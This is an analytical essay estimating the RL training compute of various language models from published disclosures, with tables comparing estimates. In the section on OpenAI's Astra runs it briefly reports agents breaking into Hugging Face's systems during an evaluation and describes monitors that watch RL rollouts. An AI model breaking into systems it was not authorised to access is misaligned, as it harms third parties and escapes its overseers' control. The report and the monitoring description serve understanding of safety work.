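The report also mentions 16 rounds of off-policy updates per batch of generated answers. If each round used a different sixteenth of the batch, as in R1-Zero, the policy trained once on each rollout, which takes 8N FLOP per generated token before accounting for dynamic sampling. If each round used the whole batch, the figure would be 98N. The estimate from GPU-hours doesn't directly depend on this choice, but 16 full passes would probably have raised utilisation above the usual range for RL.

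Before RL, MiniMax continued pretraining an earlier model on 7.5 trillion tokens, which took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. RL used between 0.4% and 4.4% as much compute. As a percentage of all pretraining compute, RL must be lower, since the earlier model had already been pretrained.

### Magistral: batch sizes without steps

*Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, describes two reasoning models. Mistral trained Magistral Medium, whose weights are not open, for reasoning with RL alone. It fine-tuned Magistral Small, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters, on Medium's answers before applying RL.

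The RL stage for Small used batches of 2,048 answers, and each answer could reach about 32,000 tokens before a length penalty applied. Mistral dropped the reference model because it found the extra compute unjustified, and it made one update per batch. At 8N FLOP per token, a step takes 3.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP if answers average 10,000 tokens, and 1.3 × 10¹⁹ if they average 32,000. The description of the run doesn't include the number of steps, so we can't calculate the total compute from these figures.

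The software forms batches only from groups that contain both good and bad answers, so 2,048 counts the answers left after filtering. If half the groups were unusable, a step took a quarter more compute.

During Magistral Medium's RL run, Mistral raised the length limit from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then 32,000. Longer answers filled more of the key-value cache memory, so Mistral cut the batch size from about 8,000 answers to 4,000 and then 2,000. An estimate that applies the final batch size to the whole run could miss up to three quarters of the rollouts.

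*Magistral* also describes work that a count of the RL stage's compute would omit. To find problems of suitable difficulty, Mistral had one of its models write 16 solutions to each problem in its mathematics set, then used the problems that passed this filter to train a 24-billion-parameter model with RL. That model wrote another 16 solutions to each problem in the original set. About 501,000 problems had passed the format checks, so the second round alone produced at least 8 million answers, equivalent to about 3,900 batches of 2,048.

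After grading, 38,000 mathematics problems remained. Generating an answer takes 2N FLOP per token, compared with 8N for generating it and training on it. If the answers were equally long, the second round of grading took as much compute as about 980 RL steps for Magistral Small. This compute could reasonably be divided between the two models, since the grading served both, but for a run of a few hundred steps it could exceed the compute used for the RL itself.

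### What DeepSeek's 10% refers to

DeepSeek's post-training budget for V3.2 was more than 10% of the pretraining cost. This budget covers fine-tuning as well as RL, and any estimate of its size depends on what counts as the pretraining cost.

V3.2 descends from DeepSeek-V3, whose pretraining took 2.664 million H800-hours according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Ten per cent of that is about 266,000, slightly more than MiniMax used for M1. DeepSeek also continued the pretraining on about 946 billion tokens to introduce the new attention design. At V3's rate of 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens, that took roughly 170,000 more. If "pretraining cost" meant only this continued pretraining, the budget could be as low as 17,000 H800-hours. That seems unlikely for a project that trained several specialists, each with large-scale RL, and then ran thousands of steps of mixed RL.

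"Cost" most naturally means money or GPU-hours, and RL's share of FLOP is then much smaller than its share of cost. If RL took nearly all of the 266,000 GPU-hours and ran at 1–10% utilisation, it used 0.9–9.5 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.3–2.9% of V3's pretraining FLOP. If DeepSeek meant FLOP, the figure is at least 3.3 × 10²³. The two readings therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of 3.5 to 35.

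DeepSeek-V3's own post-training took only 5,000 H800-hours, or 0.2% of its pretraining. That figure can't include training the R1-series models that V3 learned to reason from, because the whole R1 project took 147,000 hours, or 5.5% of V3's pretraining. Counting only V3's own post-training, the share of compute grew more than 50-fold between V3 in December 2024 and V3.2 in December 2025. Compared with the R1 project, it less than doubled if V3.2's share was close to 10%.

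### Figures that cover part of a pipeline

*Olmo 3* reports how long each stage took because its developers consider a single dollar figure unrepresentative. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter model took about nine days, covering supervised fine-tuning, RL and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without generating new ones. The developers ran each stage several times with different settings, so the final RL run may account for a small part of the nine days. Evaluating checkpoints also used a larger share of the compute than in pretraining, since reasoning models write long answers to test questions. Calculating RL's GPU-hours from the nine days would require the number of GPUs in each stage and a way to separate training from evaluation.

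*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a 106-billion-parameter model (12 billion active) from the company Prime Intellect. Its RL ran on up to 512 H200s. Running 512 H200s for a day provides about 12,300 GPU-hours, or 0.4–4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP at 1–10% utilisation. Utilisation may have been near the top of this range or above it, because the software starts a new group of rollouts whenever one finishes instead of waiting for the longest answer.

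Estimating INTELLECT-3's RL compute from its training batches would give too low a figure, because the software discards groups of rollouts that the policy always solves or always fails, as well as rollouts that span too many versions of the policy. Comparing RL compute with pretraining compute requires figures from Z.ai, which pretrained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, the model Prime Intellect started from.

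The clearest ledger is in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a model for Indian languages.

| Stage | H200-hours |
| --- | --- |
| Continued pretraining, all phases | about 35,250 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 17,205 |
| RL, 40 steps | 763 |
| Conversion to 8-bit numbers | 8 |

RL used 2.2% as many GPU-hours as continued pretraining, and fine-tuning used about 23 times as many as RL. The ledger covers only the runs that produced the released checkpoints and excludes tests, retries, discarded runs and the generation of translated data.

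### An agent from 2026, counted in full

*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) is a research project, not a commercial release, but a few lines in its compute appendix are enough to establish the size of its main training run. It trains an agent on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which the agent completes everyday tasks. The main run had 90 steps, with 90 tasks per step and 32 rollouts per task, for a total of 259,200 rollouts. The rollouts averaged 42.5 turns, with 2,417 tokens in the prompt and 10,979 after it.

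Multiplying the rollouts by their average total length gives

259,200 × (2,417 + 10,979) ≈ 3.47 × 10⁹ tokens.

The paper reports exactly this number, from its logs, as the tokens "processed across generation and training". The multiplication shows that the total counts each token once, although the wording could suggest that it adds the tokens of both stages. The match also suggests that the 10,979 tokens include the apps' outputs, since counting those separately would make the total higher.

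The next table gives the FLOP per 10 billion active parameters, so readers can scale the count to a model of any size. The count leaves out attention and assumes the policy trained once on every rollout. Scoring adds little compute if programs check the outcome of each task.

| Term | Tokens | FLOP per 10 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generation, if the cache lasts the whole rollout | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 6.9 × 10¹⁹ |
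| Update | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 2.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Total, leanest version | | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Recomputed probabilities and reference model | 3.5 × 10⁹ each | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Total with both | | 4.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Rereading, if the cache is lost after every turn | 8.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10²¹ |
| Total with rereading | | 2.1 × 10²¹ |

If the history grew evenly over the 42.5 turns, as assumed in the rereading row, the policy would process about 342,000 tokens per rollout instead of 13,400. Sharing the prompt among the 32 rollouts would reduce the lowest total by only about 4%, and a second pass over the rollouts would add 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

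The run took 42 hours on 64 GPUs, or about 2,690 GPU-hours. If these were H100s, they could have performed 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP at peak speed. The totals then imply these utilisation rates for two possible model sizes.

| Count | 10 billion active parameters | 30 billion active parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leanest version | 3% | 9% |
| Recomputed probabilities and reference model | 4% | 13% |
| The same with rereading after every turn | 22% | 66% |

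The larger model's GPU-hours practically rule out losing the cache on every turn. For the smaller model, 22% hardware utilization would be high for RL but possible, because reprocessing text in parallel uses the hardware efficiently. A sensible range is 2.8–4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per 10 billion parameters, with a worst case of 2.1 × 10²¹ for a small model.

The appendix also gives an average "actor MFU" (model FLOP utilisation for the policy) of 0.80. Applying 80% to the whole run would give 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the model would need about 275 billion active parameters to use that much in the leanest version. The 0.80 probably covers only the updates, like the MFU figure in verl, and is suspiciously high even for those, so the token count is a much safer basis for an estimate.

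This agent's rollouts got shorter as it improved, so multiplying the number of rollouts by the finished model's average rollout length would underestimate the total tokens. The same calculation would overestimate them for R1-Zero.

In one of the paper's comparisons, the agent scored 16.4 points lower with 8 rollouts per task than with 32 after the same number of steps, but the 8-rollout run had also used only a quarter as many rollouts in total. The paper acknowledges that this mixes the effect of larger groups with that of more compute, and calls a comparison at equal compute the most important remaining check on its central claim.

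### The disclosures compared

The table puts the estimates together. Where FLOP come from GPU-hours, they assume 1–10% utilisation.

| Model | What the estimate uses | RL compute | Relative to pretraining | Main gap in the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | GPU-hours | 5,000 H800-hours for all post-training | 0.2% of GPU-hours | RL of the R1 models it learned from |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, 2025 | GPU-hours | 140,000 H100-hours, 0.5–5 × 10²² FLOP | 0.01–0.12% of FLOP | Utilisation |
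| Phi-4-reasoning, 2025 | Steps, problems, rollouts | 5–8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | below 0.01% of FLOP | Average length |
| MiniMax-M1, 2025 | GPUs, duration, price | 258,000 H800-hours, 0.9–9 × 10²² FLOP | 0.4–4.4% of FLOP for continued pretraining | Steps and tokens |
| Magistral Small, 2025 | Batch size, length limit | 0.4–1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per step | unknown | Number of steps |
| Olmo 3 32B, 2025 | Duration | part of nine days | unknown | RL's part, number of GPUs |
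| INTELLECT-3, 2025 | Largest number of GPUs | up to 12,300 H200-hours per day | unknown | Total GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 2025 | Share of pretraining cost | above 266,000 H800-hours for all post-training | above 10% of cost | Unit, RL's part |
| Indic-first model, 2026 | GPU-hours | 763 H200-hours, 0.3–2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.2% of GPU-hours for continued pretraining | Discarded runs |

R1-Zero took about 100,000 H800-hours, MiniMax-M1 about 260,000 by June 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2 probably at least that much for all post-training by December. By these figures, the largest disclosed budgets grew about 2.6-fold during 2025, far less than the tenfold growth every few months that Epoch AI considered for leading developers. However, V3.2's figure is only a lower bound, and its actual budget could be well above that.

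Some RL runs are still small. The Indic-first model's 2026 RL stage took less than a hundredth of the GPU-hours R1-Zero used, and the AppWorld agent used only a few thousand GPU-hours. Neither run shows how much RL compute the largest open models of 2026 used, so the table gives no good basis for extending the trend beyond 2025.

Post-training's share of compute can also understate its growth when pretraining grows. By the pretraining formula, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about three times as many FLOP to pretrain as V3. If DeepSeek kept post-training at the same share of FLOP, post-training compute would also have about tripled.

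### Why a strong model may show little RL compute

In its experiments with Magistral Small, Mistral directly tested how far training on another model's reasoning can replace RL. It trained the same 24-billion-parameter model in three ways and compared the results on benchmarks including AIME competition problems and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
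| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on Medium's answers | 65.4% | 55.6% | 63.4% |
| RL alone | 65.8% | 51.9% | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL | 70.7% | 62.8% | 68.2% |

On the mathematics problems, fine-tuning alone did about as well as RL alone. A count of RL compute would be zero for the fine-tuned model and could be large for the RL model. The fine-tuned model still depended on earlier RL, since Medium had already gone through it and many of the answers came directly from that run. Once the answers exist, a student can learn from them at 6N FLOP per token, without generating groups of rollouts and discarding the useless ones. Mistral trained on the answers for four passes.

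RL after fine-tuning still added 5.3 points on AIME 2024 and 7.2 on AIME 2025, but it started from a much better model. A developer who begins at 65% can reach a competitive score with a short RL stage. Beginning with a model that can't yet reason at length takes more RL compute, because RL has to produce the whole improvement.

The same explanation fits both of Epoch AI's early cases. Llama-Nemotron Ultra was first trained on data from DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-4-reasoning on data from OpenAI's o3-mini. Epoch AI therefore doubted that these models' RL compute revealed much about models that had advanced the frontier, and warned against inferring the scale of RL from benchmark scores. The same caution applies to DeepSeek-V3's 5,000 hours.

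For a fair comparison, an entry in the table should name the model that supplied the reasoning data. If another company trained that model, the student's developer may know how many tokens the teacher generated but not how much RL compute went into training it. Phi-4-reasoning, for example, was trained on reasoning data from o3-mini, whose RL compute isn't public.

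## What closed developers' statements about RL compute establish

OpenAI's silence about o3-mini's RL compute is typical. Epoch AI found in 2025 that most leading developers had disclosed little about how they train reasoning models. Outsiders usually have to make do with a sentence from a launch post or a chart on a slide. Before using one of these in an estimate, it helps to ask five questions:

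- What is the comparison? "Ten times more" can refer to a company's previous model, its previous RL run or a competitor's.
- What is the unit? Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on more than 100,000 units of a Blackwell system. The headline of PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* counts GPUs, but the text below it counts server racks. Each of these racks holds 72 GPUs, so the two readings differ 72-fold.
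- Does the figure cover RL alone or all training? In a post that Backlist reproduces, Elon Musk announced that a Grok base model had finished training and that RL would begin in a few days. By "training" he evidently meant pretraining.
- Does it cover the final run or the whole programme? Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably took more, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.
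- If there is a chart, do its axes have numbers? One chart in xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the launch post for that model, plots test accuracy against an axis labelled "Compute" that has none. Readers can see that accuracy rose, but not whether compute doubled or grew a thousandfold along the way.

### OpenAI's chart of o1 and o3

In the livestream that announced o3, OpenAI showed scores on the AIME mathematics competition plotted against training compute. The final version of o3 had 10 times as much compute as o1. The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis measured.

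Epoch AI argues that the compute shown on OpenAI's chart is almost certainly RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on AIME. If the chart showed total training compute, that version would probably have solved almost nothing, because AIME was hard for even the best models until late 2024. OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 that each stopped early in pretraining, which makes little sense.

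A rough calculation supports reading the axis as RL compute rather than total training compute. If o3's total training had taken 10²⁶ FLOP, the earliest o1 would have taken 10²², about a thirtieth of what GPT-3 took in 2020. It is hard to believe that such a model could solve 25% of the problems. If the axis shows RL compute, the low-compute versions of o1 are fully pretrained models at the start of RL, and 25% is plausible.

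The chart is therefore good evidence that OpenAI increased RL compute about tenfold between the two models, but total training compute may have grown much less. If both models used the same amount of pretraining compute, and o1's RL used 1% of that amount, a tenfold increase in RL compute would raise the total by only 9%. If o1's RL used 20% of that amount, the total would rise 2.5-fold.

Epoch AI also notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company measures RL compute. The axis might leave out the compute used to generate rollouts, for instance. In that case, if o1 was trained on every token it generated and o3 on only a fifth of them, a tenfold increase in update compute would mean a twentyfold increase in total RL compute for the leanest version of GRPO.

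The chart gives no absolute amounts, so estimating o3's compute in FLOP requires a starting figure for o1. Epoch AI suggested using its early estimate for DeepSeek-R1, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, because the two models had similar scores. That would put o3 at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Starting instead from the 1.2–1.5 × 10²² FLOP that DeepSeek's later disclosures imply for R1-Zero would make the o3 estimate 40 to 50 times lower. Neither estimate is reliable, because o1 is probably a larger model than R1 and OpenAI may have trained it more or less efficiently. I would take only the tenfold ratio between o3 and o1 from the chart.

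### Amodei's one million dollars

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that all companies were still spending little on the RL stage, and that spending roughly $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working quickly to raise this spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

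The unit of Amodei's RL figures is clear, but he doesn't name a model, and Epoch AI couldn't tell whether he was describing actual runs or giving an illustration. He knew Anthropic's spending first-hand and presumably had to guess at other companies' spending. In the essay, he distinguishes the cost of training one model from the cost of all research when he discusses DeepSeek-V3, but he doesn't apply this distinction to the RL figures.

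DeepSeek's R1 is the one case we can check. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1-Zero at $202,000 and of the whole R1 project at $294,000, both within Amodei's range. This suggests that he had the right order of magnitude for R1, which he thought was similar in scale to o1, but it doesn't tell us what OpenAI or Anthropic spent.

At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 H100-hours. With utilisation of 1–10%, that is 0.2–1.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

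The larger sums are easier to misread. Epoch AI converted Amodei's "hundreds of millions" of dollars into more than 10²⁶ FLOP by scaling up from DeepSeek-V3, whose pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost about $6 million. At that rate, $300 million would buy 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the 1–10% utilisation assumed here for RL, it would buy only 0.5–5 × 10²⁵, which is 3 to 30 times less. Amodei was also describing plans, and he gave no date or company. Anyone who took these sums for spending in early 2025 would have been off by a factor of several hundred.

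Amodei had a reason to stress how cheap RL was. He was arguing for US controls on chip exports to China, and R1's success had led people to doubt that the controls worked. If reasoning models were cheap to build only for a short time, a Chinese company could build one early and still fall behind later for lack of chips. DeepSeek's own figures fit his account, so I doubt that this motive distorted his numbers much.

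### Grok 4 and the many meanings of "ten times"

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported using its 200,000-GPU cluster, Colossus, to run RL "at pretraining scale". It also claimed that the run used over ten times as much compute as "had been used previously". xAI made other comparisons during the launch stream, which are recorded in an error-ridden machine transcript, Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025).

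| Who made the comparison | Grok 4 compared with |
| --- | --- |
| xAI, in its launch post | Compute "used previously", without naming the model or company |
| Musk, on the stream | Grok 3's training, which he put at ten times Grok 2's |
| Another speaker on the stream | The RL compute of any other model |
| Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* | Grok 3's RL compute |

The opening slide of the Grok 4 launch stream showed the same amount of pretraining for Grok 3 and Grok 4. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025), like many observers, took the launch to mean that xAI had spent as much compute on Grok 4's RL as on its pretraining. If that is right, and Grok 4's RL also took ten times as much compute as Grok 3's, then Grok 3's RL used 10% as much compute as its pretraining. The tenfold increase in RL compute would then have raised total training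 compute only about 1.8-fold, from 1.1 to 2 times the pretraining amount.

For Musk's version to be literally true, Grok 4's RL would have to use 10 times as much compute as its pretraining, for a total of 11 times the pretraining amount. The two readings of the launch therefore give RL estimates that differ by a factor of ten. Under the first reading, Grok 4 would have had about 18 times as much training as Grok 2, rather than the hundred times Musk claimed.

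The first reading seems much more likely. According to R&D World, the xAI researcher Tony Wu said on the stream that the extra compute between Grok 3 and Grok 4 went into reasoning and RL. Musk was probably combining two tenfold increases, one in pretraining for Grok 3 and one in RL for Grok 4.

"Equal" could easily mean equal GPU-hours. xAI described its RL run by the size of the cluster, and companies have to divide GPU time between projects. If pretraining ran at 25% utilisation, the middle of Epoch AI's range, and RL ran at 3–10%, then with equal GPU-hours RL would have used only 12–40% as many FLOP as pretraining.

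The time between releases also makes equal GPU-hours more plausible than equal FLOP. If pretraining took three months on 100,000 GPUs, then on 200,000 GPUs, RL would take six weeks to use the same number of GPU-hours, but between just under four months and just over a year to use the same number of FLOP. Grok 4 was released only about five months after Grok 3. RL could still have matched pretraining in FLOP if it ran unusually efficiently or began before Grok 3's release, but I think equal GPU-hours is the safer reading.

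xAI's efficiency claim causes another problem. The company credited new infrastructure and algorithms with a sixfold gain in the compute efficiency of training, but didn't define efficiency. If each GPU did six times as much useful arithmetic per hour, a tenfold increase in FLOP would need only 1.7 times as many GPU-hours. A tenfold increase in GPU-hours would then mean 60 times as many FLOP. If the gain was instead in how much the model learned from each FLOP, neither conversion applies.

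The number of GPUs isn't enough to estimate the total RL compute, since xAI didn't publish how long the RL run lasted. If all 200,000 GPUs were H100s, each day of RL would add 0.2–1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 1–10% utilisation. The launch post is compatible with both a two-week run and a three-month run.

Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4's total training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It started from what was known about Grok 3 and made assumptions about the scale-up, using xAI statements it called "often vague". The estimate therefore can't independently confirm xAI's claims.

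### Cursor and the share of the base model

Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has made the boldest claims about post-training. It builds its Composer models on base models it didn't pretrain. Cursor reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1, on the same base model, and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. If RL accounted for nearly all the post-training compute, and that total only slightly exceeded the pretraining compute, Composer 1's RL used about 5% as much compute as pretraining.

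Cursor didn't name the base model or give a unit. "More than pretraining" means much less compute if the base model was small, so the claim supports a ratio above 1 but no absolute figure.

A month later, Cursor released Composer 2, again without naming its base model. Users traced it to Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson then said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, which means the remaining three quarters include RL. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead reports that a quarter "of the pretraining" came from the base. Taken literally, this would mean that Cursor did three times as much pretraining as Moonshot and then added RL. eWeek's version is probably correct, because The Decoder itself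 describes Cursor's contribution as fine-tuning and continued training.

Cursor put its own additional training at 85% of the total for Composer 2.5. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes the chart behind this figure, in which Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 account for 7.5% each. Moonshot built K2.5 from K2, so the base includes both shares, or 15%. Dividing 85 by only one of them would double the ratio of Cursor's training to the base.

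| Model | Date | Cursor's own training, relative to the base's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | more than 1 |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | about 3 |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | about 5.7 |

The growth from 3 to 5.7 is plausible, since Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. But these ratios include continued pretraining of Kimi K2.5 on more data as well as RL. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the continued pretraining but doesn't give its size. RL used more compute than the base's pretraining only if it made up more than 18% of Cursor's own training. That seems likely, since Cursor stresses RL so heavily, but the chart doesn't show RL's share. RL took about 2.8 times as much compute as the base's pretraining if it was half of Cursor's training, and a little over half as much if it was a tenth.

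Cursor's figures are easier to convert into an approximate total than xAI's, because Cursor's base is an open model and outsiders can estimate its training compute from its active parameters and training tokens. If Kimi K2 and K2.5 together took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, Cursor's 85% share would be 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The calculation is valid only if the percentages refer to FLOP. If Cursor compared GPU-hours or dollars, its share of the FLOP would be smaller, because part of its training was RL, which performs fewer FLOP per GPU-hour or dollar than pretraining.

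Cursor has also announced that it is training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, using "10x more total compute". It makes little difference whether "total" for Composer 2.5 includes the Kimi base. If it does, the new model gets 10 times the compute used for Composer 2.5 and its base combined, and if it covers only Cursor's own training, the new model gets 8.5 times that combined amount. But Cursor hasn't said how much of the compute will go to RL, and a model trained from scratch needs a full pretraining run, which Cursor didn't have to do for Composer 2.5.

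### OpenAI's Astra runs

Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI has described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. The company's president, Greg Brockman, called it the first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "big bets" on pretraining, RL and alignment but gives no amount for any of them.

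This supports the claim that Astra had more hardware than earlier models, but it doesn't show how the work was divided between stages, which greatly affects the compute estimate. If the GPUs were GB200s, a month on 100,000 of them would yield 1.0–2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in pretraining at 15–35% utilisation, and 0.6–6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in RL at 1–10%. OpenAI also told reporters that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training, and it is unclear whether the 100,000 GPUs include those that ran the other models.

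Two OpenAI posts about safety give more detail on how the company organises RL. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in RL on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment. The company kept its "largest planned frontier RL run" on hold for longer while it tested the safeguards with smaller runs and evaluations. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that OpenAI had held back certain larger RL runs for future versions of Astra, had restarted the large frontier run on 28 August, and was still delaying some smaller experimental runs.

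OpenAI therefore treats RL as a set of separate jobs that it can schedule, pause and restart independently. Some are for models close to release, some for later versions of the same model and some for experiments. Anyone giving a figure for "Astra's RL compute" would need to specify which version it covers and whether it includes RL done on earlier versions. The small runs that OpenAI used to check its safeguards would count towards the programme's compute but not the final run's.

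Neither post gives the size of a run. "Largest" most naturally compares this run with OpenAI's other RL runs, so the run could use a twentieth of Astra's pretraining compute or several times as much as pretraining did. It is also unclear whether the run had used any compute before the pause, since "planned" suggests it hadn't started and "restarted" suggests it had.

The 100,000-GPU figure describes Astra's training run, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many GPUs the paused jobs used. Some of that hardware may also have switched to other work during the pause. We therefore can't conclude that OpenAI gave up 34 million GPU-hours of RL by multiplying 100,000 GPUs by the two-week pause.

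The August post gives one useful number, an estimate of the compute used for monitoring, which RL compute counts don't usually include. OpenAI now monitors all RL that uses tools for its most capable models. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, and says this varies a lot between workloads.

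If that percentage refers to FLOP, monitoring the rollouts in the running example would take about 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 3% of the example's total. If it refers to GPU-hours and generation takes 80% of them, monitoring adds 16%. The monitors don't supply rewards, so a count of training compute could reasonably leave them out, but a budget for RL has to include them.

### Reasons to overstate, understate or stay silent

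A large compute figure is good advertising. xAI wanted to show investors and customers that its cluster gave it an advantage, so it had reason to choose the most impressive comparison. Cursor had drawn criticism for not naming Kimi, which its co-founder Aman Sanger admitted was a mistake, and attributing a high share of the compute to its own training made the product look less like someone else's model. The ambiguities above leave plenty of room to pick favourable units and boundaries, and I expect such companies to do that more often than they invent numbers.

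Developers also have reasons to give a low figure. They might want to look efficient, or to stay below a regulatory threshold by leaving judge and specialist models out of the count. A figure that covers only the final run also makes building a competing model look easier than it is.

Almost any company has a reason to withhold absolute compute figures, since it can use a ratio or an unlabelled chart to show progress without telling competitors how much compute the progress took. A company's decision to withhold them therefore doesn't indicate that its RL run was small. Companies with striking increases are the most likely to report them, so the known cases probably overstate how fast RL compute has grown at a typical developer.

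OpenAI's posts from August and September 2026, by contrast, are meant to show that the company will delay valuable work for safety, and the delay looks like a bigger sacrifice if it affects the largest run. I see little reason to doubt that the pause happened, since many employees would know if it hadn't. I am less confident that the run was the largest, because no outsider can compare it with the others.

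Cursor's percentages are easier to test than xAI's multiples. Moonshot knows how much compute its base models took to train and could object if Cursor's 15% figure were far off. Outsiders can't check xAI's claimed tenfold increase in the same way, because no one outside the company knows how much RL compute Grok 3 received.

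## How large RL's share of training compute has become

RL started as a small addition to pretraining. For InstructGPT, the 2022 version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Ouyang and colleagues report the compute of each stage in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP | Relative to pretraining |
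| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining of GPT-3 | 3,640 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.13% |
| RL | 60 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1.6% |

An outside estimate was much lower, at about 0.2%. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) multiplies the 256,000 rollouts of the RL stage by 2,048 tokens, the longest text GPT-3 could handle, and divides by the 300 billion tokens of pretraining.

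The ratio of token counts leaves out the compute for generating the rollouts and running the reference model, but counting 10N FLOP per token raises the share only to 0.3%. Most of the gap between that and 1.6% probably comes from ordinary text, since OpenAI mixed pretraining updates into the RL stage after RL alone made the model worse at some standard language tasks. The remaining 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP would cover about eight tokens of such text for every rollout token. If this explanation is right, less than a fifth of the 1.6% went into learning from rewards.

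Training DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 0.3–0.7% as many FLOP as pretraining its base model, so reasoning training at DeepSeek began at a share of pretraining compute no higher than InstructGPT's.

### Relative to pretraining, or as a share of the total

If RL uses r times as much compute as pretraining, its share of their combined compute is r/(1 + r). The ratio and the share are almost equal when r is small, but the gap between them widens as r grows. The last column below shows how another tenfold increase in RL compute would change total compute if pretraining stayed the same.

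| RL relative to pretraining | RL as a share of the total | Total after ten times more RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 50% | 5.5 times |
| 300% | 75% | 7.8 times |

### Epoch AI's convergence argument

In May 2025, Epoch AI argued that the fast growth of RL compute would have to end soon. The argument has four steps:

1. OpenAI's o3 had ten times as much RL compute as o1 and came out four months later. RL compute might therefore be growing tenfold every three to five months.
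2. RL was still below the scale of the largest training runs, which had passed 10²⁶ FLOP, but probably by less than three orders of magnitude. Epoch AI used DeepSeek-R1, which it then put at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, as a rough guide to the leading models.
3. At that rate RL compute would reach the scale of the largest runs "perhaps within a year".
4. RL can't take more compute than training as a whole, so from then on it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

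Epoch AI thought that progress in reasoning might slow at the same point. It added that RL might stall earlier for lack of suitable problems, or that better data and algorithms might sustain progress after compute growth slowed.

If RL compute grows tenfold every m months and the limit grows fourfold a year, the time until they meet is

years = log₁₀(limit / RL compute) / (12/m − log₁₀ 4).

Several of the inputs have since changed. DeepSeek's disclosures imply that R1-Zero used 1.2–1.5 × 10²² FLOP, 40 to 50 times less than Epoch AI assumed. The limit was also higher by July 2026, when Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six.

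| Inputs | Tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's original inputs | 8 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| Corrected R1-Zero | 14 months | 19 months | 26 months |
| Corrected R1-Zero, higher limit and fivefold growth | 17 months | 24 months | 32 months |

With the corrected inputs, RL would reach the limit around May 2027 in the middle case. But xAI released Grok 4 two months after the forecast, and on the most plausible reading of its launch, the model used about as many GPU-hours for RL as for pretraining. R1 seems to have been a poor guide to what the richest developers were doing. If RL took half of the 246 million H100-hours that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and ran at 3–10% utilisation, it used 1.3–4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is roughly 1,000 to 3,000 times the RL compute of R1-Zero, which was released half a year earlier.

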